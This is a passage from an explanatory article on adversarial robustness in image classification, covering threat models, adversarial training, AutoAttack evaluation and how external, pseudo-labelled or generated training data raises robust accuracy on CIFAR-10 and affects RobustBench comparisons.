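# Disclosure of extra training data in adversarial robustness research

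## What does a robustness score measure, and what counts as extra training data?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In image classification, the change is often too small for a person to see, so a model may label a picture "truck" when it still plainly shows a frog. Researchers in adversarial robustness propose training methods, called defences, that make models harder to fool. They compare defences mostly by one robustness score, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The score depends on the training images as well as the training method. A benchmark supplies a fixed training set. Any training data beyond that set counts as extra data, and many high-scoring models have used some.

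### What the attacker may do

Write $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the classifier, which gives every class $c$ a score $f(x)_c$ and picks the class with the highest one. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's public leaderboard, define a successful adversarial perturbation as a change $\delta$ for which

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \delta \in \Delta .$$

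The set $\Delta$ contains every change the attacker may make. A threat model defines what the attacker may do, which in this literature is mainly a choice of $\Delta$. The usual choice limits the size of each change $\delta$, so that $\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$. When $p = \infty$, the norm is the largest absolute value of any entry of $\delta$, so the limit applies to each colour value of each pixel separately.

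On CIFAR-10, the small-image benchmark that most of this research uses, the standard limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, and the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. The attacker also knows the model completely, including its weights, which is called the white-box setting.

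Researchers chose these limits so that no allowed change should alter the true label. Croce and colleagues concede that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for broader robustness. Scores under different limits are not comparable. The same leaderboard uses a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, and has a separate ranking for $p = 2$, where the limit applies to the overall size of the change. On the leaderboard page, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, the maintainers even attach a note to entries that used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

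Two accuracies follow. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when the attacker may alter each one within the threat model:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_c f(x_i+\delta)_c = y_i \ \text{ for all } \delta \in \Delta\right].$$

Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always choose to leave the input unchanged. In the table of models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software, one network with ordinary training has a clean accuracy of 94.78% but a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

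### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs altered during training to make it fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

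Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of images and labels, and $L$ for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, the training program attacks the current model, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary ones. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the step

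$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Each step works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss, then moves the value by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The operator $\Pi$ then brings the image back within the limit if the move took it outside. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that this makes training take at least ten times as long as usual. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, which helps explain the size of the models on the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues surveyed the top entries and found variants of PGD adversarial training with various enhancements, including extra data.

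### Why a measured score is only an upper bound

Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a large network exactly. Croce and colleagues point out that for limits of the kind above, the problem is NP-hard even when the network has a single layer. Evaluators instead run an attack and count the test images on which it fails. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, because anyone can check the altered image. If the attack fails, the network may still not be robust there, because a better attack might have succeeded. The measured score is therefore always at or above the true one, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

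A robustness score can be too high for purely numerical reasons. Croce and Hein (2020) describe an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. PGD commonly follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. When a model gives the right class a probability very close to 1, that gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic, so the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. The attack then fails even though the model is no more robust than before.

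Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test of robust accuracy:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's outputs and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

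The different loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio. Its basic form, before the adjustment for aiming at a chosen class, is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}},$$

where $s_y$ is the score of the right class, $m$ the highest score among the wrong classes, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ the highest and third-highest scores overall. Any constant that multiplies the scores cancels out of the fraction, so the rescaling problem disappears. The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far, and the evaluator has no settings to tune.

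Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack, and a later case showed that it can overestimate robustness. A defence by Xiao and colleagues had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reached 7.40% by restarting Square Attack 30 times instead of once. They have since added a warning to AutoAttack for cases where Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2% after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, and the leaderboard does not use these methods.

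AutoAttack standardises how models are tested, but not how they are trained. Two models trained on very different sets of images can be tested under the same threat model with the same four attacks, and a reader could not tell from their scores that the training data differed.

### CIFAR-10 and the collection behind it

CIFAR-10, created by Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images, 1,000 per class. Each test image therefore accounts for 0.01 percentage points of a score, and a half-point lead on the leaderboard amounts to 50 images.

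CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. Researchers at MIT and New York University built that collection automatically by running nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English, through internet search engines and shrinking the resulting images to 32×32 pixels. It is the obvious place to look for more images like those in CIFAR-10, since the format and origin are the same.

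The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset is also no longer available. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) list 79 million images and about 76,000 categories, and show that the categories inherited from WordNet included racial and other slurs. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) adds that the dataset contained non-consensual pornographic photographs, and that nobody had cross-checked the labels, so it is unclear whether many of them are accurate. The creators took the dataset offline around the start of July 2020. Bill Freeman, Antonio Torralba and Rob Fergus signed the letter, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Their statement, reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), explains that the dataset is too large and its images too small for manual inspection to guarantee a clean version. They asked researchers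 to stop using it and to delete their copies.

The request had limited effect. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) cites a study which found that researchers had used three retracted image collections, including Tiny Images, hundreds of times in the months after retraction. Robustness researchers also still use part of Tiny Images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues had already selected 500,000 of its images for *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and released them with their code. Croce and colleagues write that leaderboard entries with extra data often use this set.

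### RobustBench and its model names

RobustBench is the public leaderboard and model collection for adversarial robustness in image classification. Each row lists a paper, its clean and robust accuracy, the network architecture, the venue, and an extra-data flag, which marks the use of additional data. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves on the submitted weights. They exclude models whose design mainly obstructs the attacks, such as those that behave randomly at test time or have zero gradients.

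Most CIFAR-10 entries are WideResNets, a family of image classifiers whose names encode their size. In the notation, which comes from *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), the first number is the number of convolutional layers and the second is how many times wider they are than in the original residual network. WideResNet-28-10, the most common reference model, has 28 layers, ten times the original width, and about 36.5 million parameters according to *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization* (2018). WideResNet-70-16 is deeper and wider. Two entries with different numbers in their names differ in capacity, even if they were trained on the same data.

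### Five routes for extra data

The simplest kind of extra training data is labelled images from outside the training set. SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers, has a core training set of about 73,000 images and a separate set of 531,000 easier labelled images. Carmon and colleagues trained one of their comparison models on all 604,000.

Images without labels need one more step. A pseudo-label is a label that another model assigns to an unlabelled image. For their CIFAR-10 experiments Carmon and colleagues first trained a classifier with eleven outputs, the ten CIFAR-10 classes and "none of these", and used its scores to select 50,000 images per class from Tiny Images, leaving out any that lay close to a test image. An intermediate model with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 then gave each selected image a pseudo-label. The final model minimised a weighted sum of two losses,

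$$R_{\text{true}} + w\,R_{\text{pseudo}},$$

where $R_{\text{true}}$ adds up a robust loss, one that penalises predictions an attack can shift, over the CIFAR-10 training images, and $R_{\text{pseudo}}$ does the same over the selected ones. The weight $w$ lets the trainer favour the images with true labels. The result rests on 550,000 images and on two helper models, one for selection and one for labelling. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also drew unlabelled images from Tiny Images, and stresses that the source was uncurated.

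Researchers can also add images made by a generative model, which learns to produce new pictures that resemble its training set. One model in the RobustBench software, from the paper *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, has an identifier ending in "ddpm_100m", which refers to a denoising diffusion model and 100 million images. Generated images draw on outside photographs only if the generator learned from a larger collection than CIFAR-10, in which case that collection also influences the result.

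A model that starts from pre-trained weights has learned from extra images before training on the benchmark begins. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* gives the standard example. The model is adversarially trained on a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet, then on CIFAR-10 for only five epochs (passes through the training set).

The last way extra data can enter is through a second network. *MixedNUTS* (2024) blends the outputs of two already trained classifiers, a robust one from RobustBench and an accurate one pre-trained on large datasets, without training either further. The accurate one can be any classifier, even a large vision-language model. A teacher network has a similar effect, because a student model trains to match the teacher's outputs and through them learns whatever the teacher learned from additional images.

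Only some of these routes appear in a paper's dataset line, the sentence that names the training and test sets. Pre-trained weights, teachers and component networks do not. An author who fine-tunes an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 can truthfully write "we train on CIFAR-10", because the sentence describes only the fine-tuning stage. The line also omits the models that select or label images, even when the paper names the images themselves. Generated images appear only if the author considers them a dataset; an author who treats them as data augmentation, like cropping and flipping, may not mention them there. A complete line does include external images, whether their labels are true or pseudo, because they are in the final training set. Even then, the dataset's name can be ambiguous, since "SVHN" correctly describes both a set of 73,000 training images and one of 604,000. A comparison therefore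 needs each model's data condition, the full set of data its result depends on: training set, external data, generated data, pre-trained weights and labelling models.

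## How much does external data raise robust accuracy, and why?

Adding 500,000 external images to CIFAR-10's own 50,000 raises robust accuracy by roughly seven to nine percentage points in the better-controlled experiments. The same images barely help an ordinary classifier. When Carmon and colleagues added them to the training data of a classifier with no defence, its clean accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.4%. Robust classification seems to need far more data than ordinary classification, and researchers have proved this for one simple mathematical model.

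### A model in which robustness costs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, began with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, classified almost every training image correctly but only 47% of test images. It classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly. The network therefore had enough capacity to be robust on images it had seen, but this robustness did not carry over to new ones.

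To study this they used a problem with two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each example is a vector of $d$ numbers,

$$x = y\mu + \sigma z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_d),$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know and $z$ is random noise. The length of $\mu$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise level $\sigma$ may be as large as a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, which means that in high dimensions the noise in any single coordinate swamps the signal.

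A single labelled example is still enough for ordinary classification. Take $\hat\theta = yx$ as the weights and classify new inputs by the sign of $\hat\theta^\top x$. With high probability, the error is at most 1%. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, one example is no longer enough. Averaging $n$ examples, $\hat\theta_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$, brings the robust error down to 1% once

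$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ lies between $\frac{1}{4}d^{-1/4}$ and $\frac{1}{4}$. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other method can do much better. If $\mu$ is random and $n$ is below a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/d)$. That is practically as bad as always answering with the same class.

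A rough calculation shows where the $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. Set $\sigma = d^{1/4}$, ignore constants, and assume that $n$ is still small enough for noise to dominate the weights. Three quantities then decide whether the classifier gets a new example right:

$$\underbrace{\hat\theta_n^\top \mu}_{\text{signal}} \approx d, \qquad \underbrace{\sigma\|\hat\theta_n\|_2}_{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{d}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \underbrace{\varepsilon\|\hat\theta_n\|_1}_{\text{attack}} \approx \frac{\varepsilon\, d^{5/4}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

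The attack term is the most an attacker can lower the score by moving each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. With $n = 1$, signal and noise grow at the same rate, so a somewhat smaller $\sigma$ keeps errors rare in any dimension. The attack term grows faster than the signal by a factor of $d^{1/4}$ and falls below it only when $n$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

Random noise in thousands of coordinates largely cancels out, whereas the attacker's changes all push in the same direction. Most of the weight in $\hat\theta$ is noise left over from the training examples, which carries no information about the class but which the attacker can exploit. Extra examples help because averaging over them removes this noise. In this model, the number of examples needed grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, $d$ is 3,072 and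 $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. An image with twice the height and width has four times as many values and would need twice as many examples.

The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm because the attacker can cancel what the learner infers from the sample. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\mu$ is $\bar{z}$. As far as the learner can tell, new examples of class $+1$ scatter around $\bar{z}$ and those of class $-1$ scatter around $-\bar{z}$. When $n$ is small, every coordinate of $\bar{z}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of zero, so the attacker can subtract $\bar{z}$ from the positive examples and add it to the negative ones. Both classes then have the same distribution, and no classifier can tell them apart.

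The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the distribution, though. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which every coordinate is either $+1$ or $-1$, much like the nearly black-and-white handwritten digits of the MNIST benchmark. Linear classifiers still need many more examples to be robust in this model. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes any attack with $\varepsilon < 1$, so one example is enough again. A similar thresholding layer cut the amount of data their networks needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

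The theory therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust training. Their experiments also suggest this. They trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and for each subset size they kept the best result from several training settings, so that one bad setting would not skew the findings. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching the same accuracy on unaltered inputs. On SVHN, the largest of the three datasets, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

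### Why the extra images need no labels

Labelling hundreds of thousands of images is expensive. Carmon and colleagues proved that in the Gaussian model the additional examples can do without labels. They scale the noise so that $n_0$ labelled examples give a useful ordinary classifier, while a robust one needs about $n_0 \cdot \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$. Their procedure, self-training, has three steps:

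1. Average the $n$ labelled examples to get a first classifier, $\hat\theta_{\text{first}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$. With $n_0$ labels its expected error is at most one third.
2. Give each unlabelled example $\tilde{x}_i$ the pseudo-label $\tilde{y}_i = \mathrm{sgn}(\hat\theta_{\text{first}}^\top \tilde{x}_i)$.
3. Average the $\tilde{n}$ pseudo-labelled examples to get the final classifier, $\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \frac{1}{\tilde{n}}\sum_i \tilde{y}_i\tilde{x}_i$.

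With pseudo-labels, the expected robust error is at most 0.1% when $\tilde{n} \ge 288\, n_0\, \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$. With true labels, the constant is 4 instead of 288, so pseudo-labels raise the proven requirement by a factor of 72. This factor is large but does not grow with the dimension.

It may seem odd that a classifier with one label in three wrong can produce a nearly perfect successor. The final weights are

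$$\hat\theta_{\text{final}} = \gamma\mu + \text{averaged noise},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. With a third of them wrong, $\gamma$ is about one third. The signal shrinks but still points in the direction of $\mu$, and only the direction matters to a classifier that looks at a sign. Meanwhile the noise averages out as $\tilde{n}$ grows.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, by Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, proves a similar result for a single labelled example. It also gives an argument that applies to any classifier. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the class that the model picks. Then

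$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \underbrace{\Pr[\hat{y}(x) \ne y]}_{\text{clean error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Pr[\hat{y}(x+\delta) \ne \hat{y}(x) \text{ for some } \delta \in \Delta]}_{\text{instability}}.$$

The second term contains no label, so a trainer can reduce it with unlabelled images. It is also the larger of the two. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 46%, so only 13 of its 54 points of robust error came from misclassifying unaltered images. Zhai, Cai and colleagues independently split the error in the same way, into an accuracy part and a stability part, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019).

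Carmon and colleagues call their training on pseudo-labelled Tiny Images robust self-training. The labelling model needs no robustness of its own, because it only has to classify unaltered images. As the robust loss for the final model they used TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues had proposed in 2019:

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\theta, x, y) = L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big).$$

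Here $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far an attack can shift it. The factor $\beta$, which they set to 6, controls the weight of stability relative to accuracy. Half of each training batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the selected Tiny Images, so each external image counted a tenth as much as an original one.

### How large the gains are

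*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports the largest set of controlled experiments. Gowal, Qin and colleagues trained more than 150 robust models at DeepMind, mostly varying one factor at a time. For most runs with external data, they reused the 500,000 images that Carmon and colleagues had released. The table lists their results alongside earlier ones. The attacks differ from row to row, so accuracies are comparable only within a row.

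| Comparison | Without external data (%) | With external data (%) | Gain (points) | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, SVHN | 75.3 | 86.0 | 10.7 | Nothing substantial |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10, certified | 58.6 | 63.8 | 5.2 | Length of training |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 8.4 | Training settings, early stopping |
| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-28-10 | 50.80 | 58.41 | 7.6 | Batch size, number of steps |
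| Gowal and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20 | 65.88 | 8.7 | Batch size, learning-rate schedule |
| *Are Labels Required?*, 34 layers | 52.58 | 53.35 | 0.8 | Loss, network width, research team |
| *Are Labels Required?*, 106 layers | 52.58 | 56.30 | 3.7 | The same, plus depth |
| ImageNet pre-training | 45.8 | 57.4 | 11.6 | Research team, training code |

SVHN gives the cleanest comparison. Carmon and colleagues trained the same network for the same number of steps, once on the core images alone and once with the additional ones, whose labels they replaced with pseudo-labels. Restoring the true labels raised robust accuracy only from 86.0% to 86.4%, so nearly all of the gain came from the images themselves. The attack limit was 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the additional SVHN images fit the task perfectly, unlike images from Tiny Images.

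On CIFAR-10, external data raised robust accuracy to 62.5%, a gain of 7.1, 8.4 or 11.7 points depending on the baseline. The best published model without external data, a slightly larger network, scored 55.4% against the same attack. Without external data, Carmon and colleagues got at most 54.1% from their own network, using the published model's settings and early stopping, which means keeping the version that does best on held-out images during training. With exactly the settings of the 62.5% model, that network reached only 50.8%. This last comparison overstates the benefit of external data because the network overfitted without it. Its robust accuracy on test images fell late in training while its clean accuracy kept rising, which did not happen with the additional images.

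Weak attacks do not explain the gain either. The figure of 62.5% was somewhat too high, since Gowal and colleagues quote an AutoAttack score of 59.53% for the same model, but even the lower score was well ahead of models trained on CIFAR-10 alone. The certified row is stronger evidence because its guarantee holds against every attack within the limit, up to a small statistical error. Carmon and colleagues derived the guarantee using randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. At a limit of 2/255, external data raised the guaranteed accuracy by 5.2 points. The model with external data trained for more steps, but training the baseline for longer had not improved it.

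Ordinary training with the external images, without a robust loss, produced a model with 0% robust accuracy, so the images do nothing for robustness on their own. Heavier editing of the original images can't replace them either. Carmon and colleagues tried Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and AutoAugment, which applies a tuned mix of distortions. These reached 51.2% and 47.4% robust accuracy, less than early stopping alone.

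For their WideResNet-28-10 comparison, Gowal and colleagues trained ten models with external data and ten without, and the scores varied by only about a quarter of a point. The models with external data also used larger batches and processed about twice as many images in total, though both groups trained on the CIFAR-10 images equally often. The gain persists in the much stronger WideResNet-70-16, whose robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 57.20% without external data and 65.88% with it, both records at the time. A slightly stronger combination of attacks lowered the first figure to 57.14%.

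The external images raised robust accuracy by 7.6 points in the small model and 8.7 in the large one, more than all the other changes between the two models combined. For the large model, Gowal and colleagues switched to the TRADES loss, averaged the weights over recent training steps, changed the activation function and went from 36 million parameters to 267 million. Together, these changes added 6.4 points without external data and 7.5 with it. Single changes of method had smaller effects. Without external data, TRADES added 1.1 points, weight averaging 1.4 and the activation function 0.8.

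External data also helps outside the standard CIFAR-10 test. With the same recipe, it raised robust accuracy from 74.50% to 80.53% when the limit applied to the overall size of the change ($p = 2$, $\varepsilon = 128/255$), and from 30.03% to 36.88% on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes.

The headline result of *Are Labels Required?* is much harder to interpret. Robust accuracy rose 3.7 points over the previous best model, from 52.58% to 56.30%, but the new network had 106 layers instead of 34. At 34 layers, training with 200,000 external images raised it by only 0.8 points, with a different loss and a somewhat narrower network than the baseline. The paper does not list a 106-layer model without external data, so it does not show how much of the remaining 2.9 points is due to depth alone. The gain at 34 layers also depends on the attack used to measure it, and was 5.1 points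 against a weaker attack of 20 steps.

The gain from pre-training is the least certain. In the comparison by Carmon and colleagues, the model that Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika pre-trained on ImageNet scored 57.4%, while the model of Mądry and colleagues, without pre-training, scored 45.8% under the same attack settings. Hendrycks and colleagues ran an attack with 1,000 restarts on a tenth of the test set, which reduced the 57.4% to 52.9%. The baseline was also weak. *Are Labels Required?* reports that a 34-layer reimplementation of plain adversarial training reached 52.9% against the 20-step attack, compared with 47.0% for the original and 57.4% for the pre-trained model. Measured against the reimplementation, the gain falls to 4.5 points, although the reimplemented network was deeper. Carmon and colleagues call the pre-trained model less directly comparable with theirs, because both the external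 data and the training method differ.

### Where more data stops helping

Wrong labels do surprisingly little harm to robust accuracy. In *Are Labels Required?*, a network trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones reached 54.1% robust accuracy against the 20-step attack. It reached 55.5% with true labels for all the images, and only 32.5% with the 4,000 labelled images alone. In a separate test with deliberately worse labelling models, robust accuracy stayed roughly flat as the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even when 48% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, it was 6.3 points above the best method without unlabelled images. The clean accuracy of ordinarily trained models, by contrast, fell by almost a point for every additional point of label error. This fits the inequality above, because training on an image with the wrong label can still help keep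 the network's prediction stable.

Carmon and colleagues found something similar when they removed most of the labels from CIFAR-10 itself. With 8,000 labels and the external images, their model matched the best one trained on all 50,000 labels without external data. The 8,000 figure somewhat understates the labels needed, because the classifier that selected the external images was trained on all 50,000.

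Irrelevant images are a bigger problem than wrong labels. When the 32,000 unlabelled images came from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy in *Are Labels Required?* dropped from 54.1% to 48.6%, still far above the baseline of 32.4%. Using a smaller network, Carmon and colleagues diluted their 500,000 images with random ones from Tiny Images. The gain was negligible with only random images, noticeable when half were relevant, and close to the full effect when 80% were. In the Gaussian model, if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples is relevant, the total number required grows by a factor of $1/\alpha^2$, so it quadruples when half are relevant. Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90–95% of their own selection was relevant, and note that many of the images labelled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

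The experiments on quantity are less consistent:

- Carmon and colleagues got about half the gain of 500,000 images from 100,000. With 40,000 their model did worse than the baseline, which they put down to training settings unsuited to so little extra data.
- In *Are Labels Required?*, the 34-layer network scored 52.64% with 100,000 external images, 53.35% with 200,000 and only 48.99% with 500,000.
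- Gowal and colleagues made new selections from Tiny Images and measured 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million.

Gowal and colleagues describe the step to a million images as detrimental, but the drop is 0.23 points, about as much as their scores varied between identical training runs. It is safer to conclude that there was no further gain. The fall at 500,000 images in *Are Labels Required?* is far too large to be explained by such variation. The paper attributes it to less relevant images, but the other two teams also took 500,000 images from the same collection and gained from them, though with different selection procedures and training. The paper also reports that its networks underfitted on the larger sets, meaning that robust accuracy was low even on the training images, so lack of capacity may have contributed.

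These results don't establish a general limit on the gain from external data. Tiny Images contains a limited number of pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, so larger selections are also less relevant on average. Carmon and colleagues decided against testing more than 500,000 images for this reason, and because they would have had to retune the training and perhaps enlarge the network. How the images are selected and weighted also matters about as much as a new training method. Gowal and colleagues' new selection of 500,000 images raised robust accuracy by 0.7 points over the original selection, and drawing 70% of each batch from the external images instead of half added 0.95 points.

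Some theoretical work shows that more data can do harm. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that additional training data can widen the gap between a robust model and an ordinary one, though both models could still improve. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) studies the robust model alone and finds that more data can help it, hurt it, or produce double descent, where the error falls, rises and falls again. But that analysis concerns accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy), which rose along with robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 experiments with 500,000 well-chosen images. In the WideResNet-28-10 runs of Gowal and colleagues, clean accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.93%.

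## Do generated images count as extra data?

Generated images have produced higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the withdrawn Tiny Images did, and the ten highest-ranked entries on RobustBench all depend on them. They are extra data in the sense that the benchmark does not supply them, but most papers that use them describe their results as achieved without external data. That description is correct if every model used to make the images was trained only on the benchmark's training set, and several published results do not meet this condition.

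### How the procedure works

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, set out a procedure that later papers follow with small changes. It resembles the self-training method of Carmon and colleagues, with a generator in place of Tiny Images. On CIFAR-10 it has four steps:

1. Train a generative model on the 50,000 training images. Separately, train an ordinary classifier with no defence on the same images.
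2. Sample new images from the generator, typically 100,000 per class.
3. Give each new image a pseudo-label from the ordinary classifier, unless the generator already produces images of a requested class. Discard poor samples if necessary.
4. Adversarially train the final classifier on batches that mix original and generated images in a fixed ratio.

The last step minimises

$$\rho\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{train}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\rho)\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{generator}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, \tilde{y}(x))\Big],$$

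where $\tilde{y}(x)$ is the pseudo-label and $\rho$ the share of original images. With $\rho = 1$ this is plain adversarial training, and with $\rho = 0$ the final classifier never sees a real photograph.

Teams filter generated images in different ways. For two of their weaker generators, Gowal and colleagues drew five million images and kept the 100,000 per class that the labelling model scored highest. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues adversarially trained another network to tell real images from generated ones, then kept the 10 million of 15 million samples that it was least able to distinguish from real images. This selection raised robust accuracy by about half a point compared with choosing at random.

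Sampling can take longer than training. Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours on four graphics cards to generate a million CIFAR-10 images, so 100 million would have taken the same machine more than three months. Other researchers can skip this step when a team releases its images, as both of these groups did or promised to do, but they then depend on that team's account of how it made the images.

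### Which generators help

Gowal and colleagues compared four generators, all trained only on CIFAR-10. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress images and to decode new ones from random codes. BigGAN and StyleGAN2 are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. DDPM is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

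As a crude fifth source they used no neural network at all. For each class they reduced the 5,000 training images to 200 coordinates, fitted a normal distribution and sampled from it, which produces blurry patches of colour. They then trained a WideResNet-28-10 with a million images from each source, at the best mixing ratio for that source:

| Source of the million images | FID (lower is better) | Robust accuracy (%) |
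|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44 |
| Normal distribution | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) is the standard measure of image quality. It compares the statistics of a pre-trained network's representations of real and generated images.

Even the blurry patches added 0.93 points. The effect is small and comes from the best of several mixing ratios, but ten baseline runs varied by only 0.39 points, and every ratio from 50% to 90% original images gave some improvement. Gowal and colleagues explain it with a theoretical argument, which assumes that the labelling model is right on all realistic images, that the generator almost never produces an image adversarial to that model, and that every kind of realistic image has some chance of being generated. Under these assumptions,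 a network with unlimited capacity becomes robust on realistic images, no matter how many unrealistic ones it also has to learn. Real networks have limited capacity, so the proportion of realistic samples matters.

A generator with a better FID does not always improve robust accuracy more. StyleGAN2 has a better FID than DDPM, but DDPM images gave 2.6 points more robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues found a wider gap on a WideResNet-34-10. Ten million diffusion images raised its robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6%, while images from a StyleGAN model lowered it to 52.5%.

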